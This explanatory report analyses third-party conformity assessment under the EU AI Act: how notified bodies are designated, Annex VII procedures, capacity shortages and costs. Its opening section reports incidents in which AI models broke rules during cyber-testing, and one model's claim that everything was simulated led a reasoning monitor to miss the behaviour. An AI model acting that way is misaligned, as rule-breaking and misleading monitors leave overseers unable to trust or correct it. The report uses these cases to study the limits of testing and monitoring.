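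Anthropic admits that its audits of Mythos 5 before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". AISI found the behaviour by accident after the model had gone on sale, while testing its skill at hacking rather than its willingness to break rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model had also lacked the safeguards Anthropic builds into its general release models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places the AISI case among several that came to light that summer. Anthropic had found three of its own by searching its records.

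Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The incident was in a batch of records that the company's first search had missed. METR had not yet tested anything, but the prospect of an outside review prompted Anthropic to look again.

These are individual cases, and people tend to publish tests that found something, so these cases don't show how often an outside tester finds nothing new. The 12 broken defences are stronger evidence that developers test their own work too gently, but a company could correct that by giving its staff the time and incentive to attack their own systems.

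#### Monitoring after the sale

Since no test catches everything, the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if it may have caused a death.

Monitoring works best when someone soon learns whether the system's output was correct. A hospital finds out within months whether a suspected tumour was real, so it can notice when a detection program gets worse. An employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so a program that ranks applicants can go on making the same mistake for years.

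Anthropic's experience shows that monitoring can miss a lot, even at a company with large resources. The company first searched about 141,000 records. After finding the fourth incident, it searched roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The larger search found no other cases as serious as the first four, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

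Anthropic also tested newer monitors on the old incidents. Those that can block an action in progress caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Tests and monitoring can therefore fail for the same reason, and a provider should not count them as independent layers of protection.

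### The study that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often certified and uncertified systems cause harm in use. That comparison is not yet possible for certificates under the AI Act, because the duties for high-risk systems only begin in December 2027.

Medical devices offer the nearest precedents. In 2016 Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared devices that first reached the market in the EU, where notified bodies assess them, with devices first approved by the FDA, which generally asked for more clinical evidence. Of the EU-first devices, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of the FDA-first devices. This suggests that the strictness of a check matters, although the companies chose where to apply first, and the EU has since tightened its rules.

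In 2025, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues counted recalls of AI medical devices. Of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised, 60 accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43 per cent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. An early recall suggests that the fault was already there when the FDA examined the device. But every device in the study had passed the FDA's check, so there were no unchecked devices to compare them with.

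A simple comparison of certified and uncertified AI systems would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to pay for a voluntary certificate. A government could avoid this problem by offering free outside tests to a random half of the companies that apply for them. If 2 per cent of untested systems caused a serious incident each year and testing halved that rate, such a trial would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

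Measuring errors directly would require far fewer systems. A market surveillance authority could draw a random sample of products on sale, some assessed by their providers and some by notified bodies, test them all on the same fresh data from real users, and compare each result with the figure in the provider's file. Authorities already have the power to run such tests when they inspect products, and the results would show how closely performance on real users' data matched what the provider had promised.

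## How a notified body is qualified, supervised and does its work

An organisation can normally issue certificates under the AI Act only after a member state has designated it as a notified body. Articles 28 to 39 of the Act set the conditions for this status and the ways to lose it. Annex VII describes the assessment that a notified body carries out.

A German testing company that already assesses medical devices as a notified body would need a designation under the AI Act to check both the AI in X-ray software and the face recognition that casinos use to spot banned gamblers. A temporary rule gives it more time for the X-ray software.

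### The application

The company applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is based. According to the European Commission's *Article 29* page, it must describe the assessments it wants to carry out, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It must also attach an accreditation certificate, "where one exists", and any valid documents about its existing designations.

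The accreditation certificate has to confirm that the company meets the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. A certificate for checking the electrical safety of X-ray machines would not be enough. Accreditation bodies therefore have to work out how their general standards apply to AI. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report that partly covers how ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to third-party certification of AI.

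A company can also apply without accreditation. It must then give the authority all the documents needed to verify its competence and monitor it later. This is more work for both sides, since the authority can't rely on an accreditation body's judgement of whether the company understands neural networks. The other member states also get more time to object.

The European Commission's *Article 28* page sets out the conditions that the authority itself must meet. The authority may not offer commercial advice or carry out the assessments that notified bodies sell. The officials who examine an applicant may not also decide on its designation. The authority also needs enough staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights. A member state may leave the examination and later monitoring to its national accreditation body.

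### What the Act requires of a notified body

Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other business with an economic interest in the system. A casino chain that plans to buy the cameras therefore could not own the body that certifies them. A notified body may still use a system it has assessed if it needs it for its own operations, for example to control access to its laboratory.

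The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independent judgement, and the European Commission's *Article 31* page names consultancy in particular. An assessor may tell the camera company that its software misses too many faces in dim light, but if he then sold the company a plan for collecting better training images, he would later have to judge his own plan. The provider may still pay for the assessment.

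A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available who know the relevant types of AI, the data and computing involved, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rule sets no minimum number of staff and requires no particular qualification, but the body needs enough expertise of its own to judge work that outsiders do for it. A company that sent every security test to a university laboratory would not qualify if none of its own staff could recognise a weak test.

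Notified bodies handle providers' confidential material, such as training data and sometimes the trained model. Their staff must keep it secret, and each body needs written procedures that bind its committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors too. A body may disclose information where the law requires it, and staff can't cite secrecy to withhold information from the notifying authority of the country where they work. The body must also meet "suitable" cybersecurity requirements. These matter because attackers who can't break into a well-protected AI company may target its tester instead.

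A notified body needs "appropriate" liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act does not set an amount. An insurer can estimate the cost of a badly inspected lift from long experience, but has very little evidence on which to base an estimate for a badly assessed face recognition system.

Many of these requirements are general, and a body can show more easily that it meets them by following harmonised standards for assessment bodies. If the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a body that meets it is presumed to meet the parts of Article 31 that the standard covers.

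Notified bodies must also avoid burdening providers unnecessarily, especially small ones, without lowering the standard of the assessment. Small and medium-sized companies may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must design. The July amendment extended this option to companies that have just outgrown that category. Under the text in EUR-Lex, notified bodies must accept the form. They can still ask for more evidence if it leaves something unclear.

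### The codes that limit a designation

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI. Since July 2026, a new Annex XIV has classified them by code. The applicant states which codes it wants, and the authority uses the same codes when it announces the designation.

There are two groups of codes for what a system is used in or for, and a third for its technology. The eleven AIP codes each stand for one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I. They run from AIP 0102 to AIP 0112, because the first law on the old list was the one on machinery, which the legislators moved elsewhere. The other codes are as follows:

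| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and systems that work by search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data, such as tables |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
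| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI |

To assess X-ray software, a notified body needs the code AIP 0111, because the Medical Devices Regulation is number 11 in Section A, and the code AIH 0204, because the software processes images. These two are enough if the software only marks suspected tumours. If it also uses a table of the patient's age and blood values, the body should have AIH 0201 as well. If a language model then drafts the radiologist's report, the body also needs AIH 0301. Software that examines images of blood samples usually belongs under AIP 0112, the code for in vitro diagnostics.

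The company needs AIB 0201 and AIH 0204 for the casino cameras. A body that assesses a system for inferring anger from callers' voices needs AIB 0203 and a technology code that depends on how the provider built the system. The code is AIH 0202 for an ordinary audio classifier and AIH 0301 for a system built on a general-purpose model, because the AIH 0202 group excludes such systems.

The codes fit agents less well. AIH 0401 mentions agentic AI, but only among technologies "not covered by other codes", and most current agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 already covers. A body that wants to assess agents would be wise to apply for both codes until the Commission or the authorities clarify which one applies.

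The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union wanted the combination of codes to ensure that bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess, but the codes are rather coarse for that. One code covers every program that learns from images or video, from mammograms to number plates, and another covers all generative AI. The authority can use the codes to prevent a body that specialises in tabular data from assessing image systems, but it still has to examine which kinds of images the applicant has expertise in. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as technology changes, although Parliament or the Council can revoke this power.

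### Notification and objections

If the company passes, the notifying authority reports it to the Commission and the other member states through an electronic system. The report includes details of the assessments, procedures and types of AI concerned, and the evidence of competence.

The company still cannot start work until the Commission and the other member states have had time to object. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they have two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the countries concerned and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

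The Commission gives each notified body a single identification number, even if the body works under several EU laws, and publishes a list of the bodies and their tasks. Providers can check the list to see whether a company that offers AI certification may issue the certificate they need. A notified body that later wants to add generative AI to its designation has to go through the application and objection procedure again.

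Bodies from outside the EU can do the work of notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU. They must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or, under the European Commission's *Article 39* text, ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

### Bodies that already assess products

Companies that assess medical devices have already proved their independence and professional competence to an authority, and the European Commission wanted to spare them from doing so again. Its *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the proposal for the July amendment, listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the start of the high-risk rules. It also promised guidelines on the competence and designation of these bodies.

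The amendment introduced a single application and assessment for bodies seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law. Bodies already designated under a product law can also use this procedure. They apply to the authority responsible for that designation, which also handles the AI Act part unless the member state has chosen another authority. A body designated under several product laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment, has to apply only once for the AI Act, and its AI Act designation then applies under all of them.

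However, the single application is available only where the product law provides for one. The Commission's memorandum described a duty on member states without mentioning this condition, so the legislators seem to have narrowed the idea. Where the product law has no such procedure, a body can still reuse the documents from its earlier designation, which should at least shorten the examination.

For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the amendment also lets a body notified under one of the laws in Section A assess the AI in products covered by that law without a designation under the AI Act. An authority must have checked, as part of that notification, that the body meets the four paragraphs of Article 31 on independence, the ban on development work and consultancy, professional competence, and staff who know the relevant types of AI.

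The last of these could exclude many bodies. An authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago is unlikely to have asked what the inspector's staff knew about training data. A medical-device body that has assessed diagnostic software for years is more likely to be able to show that its staff's knowledge of the subject was checked.

Product bodies that want to assess AI under the Act must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin only on 2 August 2028, so the temporary power covers a period when no manufacturer is required to have the assessment yet. It mainly helps manufacturers who want to be assessed early and avoid a queue.

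It is unclear whether a body that applies on time can continue if it is still waiting for its designation when the 18 months end. Article 43 sets only the deadline for applying, but the preamble limits the power itself to 18 months, which suggests that the body would have to stop. A body that applies on the last day would have about six months to obtain its designation before the duties begin. If it has no accreditation, the authority would have to notify it by about 2 June 2028 for the two-month objection period to end in time.

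The temporary power covers only products, so the testing company cannot use it for casino cameras. For biometric systems the company needs a full designation, and the duties for those systems begin earlier, on 2 December 2027.

### Subcontractors and cooperation between bodies

A notified body may give parts of an assessment to a subcontractor or a subsidiary if the provider agrees. The testing company could, for example, hire a specialist laboratory to attack the face recognition software. The laboratory must meet the requirements of Article 31, including those on independence, and the testing company must inform its notifying authority. The testing company remains fully responsible for the laboratory's work. It must keep records of the laboratory's qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontract ends, and publish a list of its subsidiaries.

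This arrangement could bring specialist evaluators into the official system without each having to become a notified body. It is less useful for a laboratory that also advises AI developers, because the ban on consultancy also applies to subcontractors.

All notified bodies must take part in a coordination group, directly or through representatives. They must also tell one another about approvals and certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, and, on request, about those they have granted. A provider refused by one body can apply to another, but the second body should know about the refusal. If a provider informally asks several bodies how strict they would be and then applies to the most lenient, there is no refusal to report.

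Agreement on methods may depend more on standards. VDE describes a forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, meant to help notified bodies carry out Annex VII assessments consistently. It covers the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement, and how work is divided between provider and assessor.

### Monitoring and loss of the designation

Articles 28 to 39 set no expiry date for a designation, so its value depends on how well the notifying authority monitors the body. The body must update its documents whenever something relevant changes, such as when its only audio expert leaves. It must report certificates it has issued, refused, restricted, suspended or withdrawn, and hand over its files on request, including providers' documentation. The Act does not prescribe how often the authority must visit.

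If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements or neglects its duties, the authority must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. It then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A restriction might remove only the code for generative AI if the body's work in that area is poor but its work on X-rays is sound. The body must inform the affected providers within 10 days.

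The authority must then report within three months on the consequences for the body's certificates, and order the body to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued. After a suspension or restriction, the other certificates remain valid if the authority does one of two things. It can confirm within one month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and set a timetable for correcting the body's problems. Or it can confirm that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime, and state whether the body can still monitor and take responsibility for the existing ones. If the body cannot, the provider has three months to show that another body has temporarily taken over.

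A full withdrawal is harder on providers. If the authority withdraws the designation of the body that certified the casino cameras, a sound certificate remains valid for nine months only under two conditions. The competent authority in the provider's country must confirm that the cameras pose no risk, and another notified body must take immediate responsibility for them in writing. The new body must complete its own assessment within 12 months. The national authority can extend the certificate by three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months. Even if the camera company has done nothing wrong, it has to find a new assessor quickly and will probably have to pay for a second assessment.

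A notified body that plans to leave the business must give at least a year's notice. Its certificates can stay valid for nine months after it stops, provided another body agrees in writing to take over and completes a full assessment within that time.

The Commission can step in if a national authority is too lenient. It must investigate where there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and can ask the member state to act. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation. This safeguard matters because a certificate from the least demanding country is valid throughout the EU.

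### The arrangements in Germany

The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, but Germany needed almost another year for its implementing act, the KI-MIG (roughly, "act on AI market surveillance and the promotion of innovation"). The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, cleared the way for it in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. The act concentrates AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur. The TÜV-Verband welcomed this and called for capable surveillance structures to follow quickly.

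Designating notified bodies is a separate task from market surveillance, and Germany already had several authorities for it. Before the act, the Bundesnetzagentur said that these authorities would also take on the AI Act's work for their products, unless the new government or the legislature decided otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur is the notifying authority for radio equipment, so it expected to handle AI in radio equipment too. For medical devices, the authority is the ZLG, a joint office of the federal states. Under that plan, the testing company would deal with the ZLG about X-ray software, because the ZLG already knows the company as a medical-device body.

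Biometric systems such as the casino cameras were harder to fit into Germany's plan, because no older product law governs face recognition as such. Germany therefore had no established authority whose work it could simply extend.

Before notification, a German testing company would normally seek a certificate from DAkkS, the German accreditation body. The certificate shortens the objection period from two months to two weeks. The AI Act also permits Germany to have DAkkS examine and monitor testing bodies on the notifying authority's behalf, which would avoid examining the same laboratory twice. But the notifying authority would then depend heavily on DAkkS's judgement, and an error by DAkkS might go unnoticed until a certified product failed.

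The Bundesnetzagentur both designates bodies and checks products on sale, which has a similar advantage and drawback. If it finds a dangerous fault in AI-equipped radio equipment, it can quickly examine the body that approved the product, but it may also have to admit that it designated the wrong one.

### An assessment under Annex VII

The full procedure in Annex VII applies to biometric systems whose providers need or choose a notified body. The company that makes the casino cameras has to apply twice, once for its quality management system and once for the product's technical documentation.

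#### Quality management

The first application lists all the AI systems that the company develops under the same quality management system and includes the technical documentation for each, even if the company wants a certificate for only one. The company also describes its rules for designing, developing and testing AI, and how it keeps them effective. It must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body.

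The notified body checks whether these rules meet the requirements of Article 17. For the cameras, it might ask who approves a new version, who decides which photographs go into the training data, and what happens when a casino reports that the software has confused two guests. The body then gives the company its decision and the reasons for it. If the company later wants to change the approved rules or add a product to the list, it has to inform the body, which decides whether a new assessment is needed.

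#### Documents and data

The second application contains the technical documentation for the cameras and, again, a declaration that no other body has received the application. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, the provider sends it to a notified body of its choice. The wording appears to allow a different body from the one that assessed the quality management, although most providers will prefer to use the same one so that they don't have to explain their product twice.

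The body examines the documents and may get full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them for its task. It can access the data remotely through a technical interface, so the company can keep sensitive photographs on its own computers. The body could then make checks that a summary in the documentation would not allow, such as searching for people who appear in both the training and the test data, or counting the faces of older women in the test data.

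#### Further tests

The body may ask the company for more evidence or tests. For example, the file might report accuracy only in good light, although casinos are often dim. The company would then have to photograph people in realistic lighting and measure how often the software mistakes one person for another.

Under Annex VII, a body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". This duty is the annex's strongest answer to the complaint that an outside assessor only rereads the provider's paperwork. But a body that trusts a well-written test report can issue a certificate without ever running the software, and the annex sets no minimum number of test cases or attacks. A stricter body could repeat the main test on its own photographs for every customer, and both would probably be acting within the law.

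#### Access to the trained model

The notified body can also obtain access to the trained model, including relevant parameters such as the weights. It must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of checking compliance, show that they were insufficient, and give reasons for its request. Intellectual property and trade secret laws still apply.

This order suits a test of ordinary accuracy, for which the body only needs the software's answers. It works less well for a security test, because a tester without the weights searches much more slowly and may miss an attack. A body could argue that failing to find an attack without the weights is never sufficient evidence that the system would resist a skilled attacker. Whether providers and courts accept that argument will strongly affect how thorough the security tests are.

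A provider that rents its model from another company may not have the weights to hand over. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the July amendment, companies can be fined for breaching this duty. A sensible provider would therefore negotiate access for a notified body before building its product on someone else's model.

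#### Certificate or refusal

If the cameras meet the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and contains the body's conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity. One condition might be that casinos use the software only with cameras above a certain resolution.

A certificate for a biometric system is valid for at most four years. The provider can apply to extend it by up to four years at a time, and each extension requires a reassessment. If the body approves a change to the system, it issues a supplement, which expires with the main certificate.

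If the system does not meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. When the problem is the training data, the body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company has to retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. For instance, if the training photographs showed hardly any people with dark skin, the company could not solve the problem by adding a warning to the manual.

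The provider must be able to appeal against the notified body's decisions, including those on certificates. The Act does not specify who hears the appeal or how long it may take. A slow appeal may be of little help to a small company with one product, even if it succeeds.

#### Audits after the certificate

The body periodically audits the company to check that it still follows its approved rules, and gives it a report each time. The company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. The body may test certified systems again during an audit. Annex VII does not fix the interval between audits or require them to include a test.

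If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault within a deadline the body sets. Its response must be proportionate. A fault that affects one rare camera model might justify a restriction, while a general failure to recognise certain groups of people would justify suspension or withdrawal.

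A market surveillance authority may allow a biometric system to be used before its assessment is complete. It may do so only for a limited time and for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, and only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. In particularly urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request permission during or after use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

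### Which steps apply to products

X-ray software is assessed under the procedure in the Medical Devices Regulation, and Article 43 of the AI Act adds selected parts of the Act's Annex VII to that procedure. The same parts apply to the other products in Section A of Annex I when a notified body assesses their AI.

| Step in Annex VII | Biometric systems | AI in Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of quality management | Yes | Yes |
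| Examination of documentation, with access to data | Yes | Yes |
| Further tests by the provider or the body | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the trained model as a last resort | Yes | Yes |
| Separate AI Act certificate for the documentation | Yes | No, the product law governs certificates |
| Retraining after a refusal because of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Annex VII rule on assessing later changes | Yes | No, the product law and Article 43 apply |
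| Periodic audits | Yes | Yes |

The Act's rules on certificates are not entirely consistent. The Act limits Annex VII certificates to five years for AI in Annex I products, but Article 43 does not list the paragraph on issuing such certificates among the parts that apply to these products. The limit may be meant for approvals of the quality management system. Medical-device law currently also limits the certificate for X-ray software to five years, so the inconsistency has little effect unless the pending reform removes that limit.

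According to the preamble to the amendment, the manufacturer can add the AI Act's requirements to the quality management system it already has under product law instead of setting up a second one. The testing company could then check both sets of requirements on the same visit. For example, an auditor who asks how the manufacturer handles complaints from hospitals can also ask whether anyone examines those complaints for signs that the software has become less accurate.

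## Whether there are enough qualified bodies, and what testing costs

Probably no organisation had been designated under the AI Act by the end of 2026, sixteen months after the rules on designation began to apply. The authoritative list is NANDO, the European Commission's public database of notified bodies. In its comments on the political deal behind the July amendment, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might begin only in early 2027. Its members would be among the first to apply, so if they were still waiting for a procedure, few or no bodies had been designated.

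Some websites present TÜV companies as notified bodies for AI, although their designations are under other laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts. A provider can check whether a company is designated under the AI Act by looking for Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 in its NANDO entry.

### Which countries can designate a body

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, nine had named both a notifying and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither.

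Germany was among the twelve, but its implementing law took effect on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Some work still remained. Earlier in July, the TÜV-Verband had urged the federal government and the states to conclude an administrative agreement right after the summer break, and to give the Bundesnetzagentur enough staff and equipment to do its job from the start.

A named authority may also be unable to act yet. Italy passed its AI law in 2025 and chose the Agency for Digital Italy as its notifying authority. But in late July 2026 Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), was still giving its opinion on the decree that would put the agency in charge of evaluating and designating bodies.

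These delays matter because a testing company has to apply in the country where it is based. In June TÜV AUSTRIA had no authority at home to apply to. A large group can apply through a subsidiary abroad instead, provided the subsidiary itself meets the requirements, but a small specialist laboratory in Vienna or Tallinn has to wait. TÜV-Verband complains in *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* that new EU laws regularly allow bodies in countries that offer accreditation early to start selling before equally qualified bodies elsewhere can.

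NANDO also listed no notified bodies for the Cyber Resilience Act on 8 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), though member states are supposed to strive for enough of them by 11 December. This suggests that the list for AI is empty partly because governments have been slow to set up the offices that designate testers, and not only because AI is hard to test.

### What happened with medical devices

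The closest precedent is the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. Legislators passed it after a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland. The regulation set stricter requirements for devices and required every notified body for medical devices to earn its designation again. Tighter supervision had already reduced the number of these bodies from roughly 80 around 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017.

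| Date | Stage of the reform | Bodies designated under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Bodies can apply | 0 |
| January 2019 | First designation | 1 |
| May 2021 | Regulation applies, a year late | 20 |
| January 2023 | Commission proposes to extend the deadlines | 36 |
| 2025 | Extended deadlines still running | About 50 |

Manufacturers held 22,793 certificates under the old directives, most of which were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies estimated that this total might reach about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the old total. The Commission published these figures in its January 2023 proposal. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, and the notified bodies blamed part of the delay on manufacturers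 who applied late or sent incomplete files.

The EU responded in 2023 by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 for makers of higher-risk devices with old certificates, and to the end of 2028 for others. It had already postponed the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic.

The sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics is an even closer precedent for what the TÜV-Verband wanted for AI. Under the old rules, about 8 per cent of these diagnostics needed a notified body, and manufacturers assessed the rest themselves. The new rules raised the share to about 80 per cent. In October 2021, seven months before the new rules were due to apply, the Commission counted six designated bodies. Legislators extended the transition in 2022 and again in 2024, and the last deadline is the end of 2029. A law requiring outside assessment of every hiring, education and credit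 system would create a similar increase in demand for assessors, who would have less experience of the product.

### Which causes would recur

Several causes of the medical-device bottleneck have no counterpart in the AI Act. Brexit removed the British notified bodies, some of them among the largest, and the pandemic interrupted factory visits. Designation was also slower because the rules required experts from the Commission and other member states to inspect each applicant together with its national authority. The AI Act leaves the inspection to the national authority and gives the others only a few weeks to object. That should save months, but fewer people will look for weaknesses in each applicant.

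The largest difference is the backlog. Medical-device makers had to replace nearly 23,000 certificates, many for products that had been on sale for years. The AI Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so its first wave of applications should be much smaller. Its size will depend on how often providers change their systems, which software companies do more often than makers of hip implants.

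As with medical devices, new bodies must qualify before they can assess anything, while the deadline for providers comes closer. If applications opened in January 2027 and the first AI body needed 14 months, as the first medical-device body did, it would be designated in March 2028, three months after the rules for biometric systems begin to apply. If its first certificate then took another 13 to 18 months, the provider would have it between April and September 2029. The lighter procedure may well be faster, but it would have to be about twice as fast to deliver a biometric certificate even by the middle of 2028.

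Product bodies have more leeway because the July amendment temporarily lets some of them assess AI before they are designated. Team-NB still thinks designation and assessment are unlikely to both finish in time for medical devices. It points out that almost two years passed "largely unused" before the deadline was postponed by only one year.

Late standards will add to assessors' work, as they did for medical devices. Assessors will have to agree on methods and thresholds with each provider, which takes more hours per system, and more biometric providers will need an assessor. Team-NB expects differing national practices, bottlenecks and capacity problems towards the end of the period, and ultimately "a failed implementation" for medical devices. It had warned in October 2025 that a shortage of bodies could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (reported by Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*).

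Team-NB's members would benefit from a light designation procedure, so they have a reason to describe a full one as unworkable. But their warning about medical devices proved right, and they know best how many applications they can handle.

### What an assessment costs

Nobody has published a reliable price for an assessment under the AI Act, because few, if any, have been sold yet. The available figures are forecasts, most of them from 2021, when the law was a proposal.

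The Commission estimated that, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, compliance would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The European Parliamentary Research Service puts the maximum in the Commission's original estimate at €10,000, and notes that the Commission conceded in 2025 that several of the costs could be higher.

The study behind these numbers, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission, also estimated that certifying a single system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10 to 14 per cent of the cost of developing it. It estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

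In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to warn that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. Researchers from CEPS objected that this applied only to a company starting from nothing, and that many companies already have a quality management system. The figure is also not an argument against outside testing itself, because a provider that assesses its own CV-screening tool also needs a quality management system and the same tests and technical documentation.

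A provider that uses a notified body must also pay its fee, spend staff time answering its questions, undergo later audits and wait for the assessment. Medical devices are again a guide to the fee. Notified bodies in that field must publish their standard fees, and they commonly charge by the hour or day. At an assumed €300 an hour, the highest CEPS estimate of €23,000 would pay for about 77 hours, or less than two weeks of one person's work, to examine the company's procedures, read the file, check the data and perhaps run tests. Annex VII would allow an assessment of that length, but it would also allow one of 400 hours, which would cost €120,000 at the same rate.

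Waiting for a certificate can cost a company more than the fee. Suppose a company expects its new camera system to earn €40,000 a month. A year's wait would postpone €480,000 of revenue, and a competitor with an older, exempt system could win some of those customers in the meantime. Under internal control, the company could start selling as soon as it finished its own assessment.

How heavy the fee is also depends on sales. A charge of €23,000 comes to €11.50 per customer for a program with 2,000 customers, but €5,750 for a specialised one that only four hospitals buy. To ease this burden, the AI Act requires fees to be reduced for small and medium-sized providers in proportion to their size. If notified bodies are in short supply, however, this could lead them to serve large customers first, because they earn less from small ones and the Act does not provide compensation for the difference.

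The July amendment brought no better estimate. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. It estimated that postponing the high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but this covers all the duties for high-risk systems, and most of those systems never go to a notified body.

### Who could do the tests

There is no public count of people in Europe qualified to assess machine-learning systems for a notified body. Public-sector figures suggest that the pool is small, or at least that governments find it hard to hire from. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit in September 2026. The European Commission estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the supervision tasks it gained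 from the amendment, and could move only 15 from other work.

Notifying authorities also need such experts, to judge whether an applicant's experts are competent. Some countries are splitting the task among several authorities. Finland has four and Slovenia five, and a Dutch draft law proposes ten. Each authority will know its own products well, but ten authorities are unlikely to all employ someone who understands attacks on neural networks. Hungary gave the whole task to its national accreditation authority, so only one authority there needs to find these experts.

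People qualified to test AI systems can also work for AI developers, consultancies and public institutes, or soon for the testers that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. The developers usually pay best. The ban on consultancy also keeps notified bodies from using many freelancers.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on staffing. Suppose the EU has 20 designated bodies with six qualified assessors each, every assessor has 1,500 hours a year for assessments, and one system takes 300 hours. The bodies could then assess 600 systems a year. That would be plenty if 400 providers applied, but if 3,000 applied in the first year, the last would wait five years. The bodies could clear all 3,000 applications in one year by spending 60 hours on each, but faults that the assessors had no time to find would emerge later, and statistics on waiting times would not show the shortage.

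### Whether demand would create the missing capacity

Opponents of wider compulsory testing point to the EU's medical-device reform as an example of a law that required more assessments than anyone could carry out. The EU extended the deadlines repeatedly, so patients did not get the stricter checks on time, and manufacturers spent years preparing for dates that moved. Waiting for assessment hurts small companies most because they have fewer other products to sell in the meantime. On this view, legislators should count the qualified testers before deciding what must be tested.

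The TÜV-Verband and other supporters can point to the same history, in which the number of bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation rose from none to about 50 because manufacturers were required to have certificates. A testing company will not hire a dozen machine-learning specialists if it may never have customers for them. The AI Act's postponements made this worse, because a company that had recruited assessors for August 2026 found that biometric providers did not need them until December 2027. Postponing the requirements because of a shortage of qualified bodies can discourage hiring, and the continuing shortage can then be used to justify another postponement.

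Voluntary certification could provide some of the missing demand. Examiners who test a care chatbot for the TÜV organisations' joint programme will learn skills they can use in official assessments. But three pilot partners provide far less work than is needed to train assessors for a whole continent.

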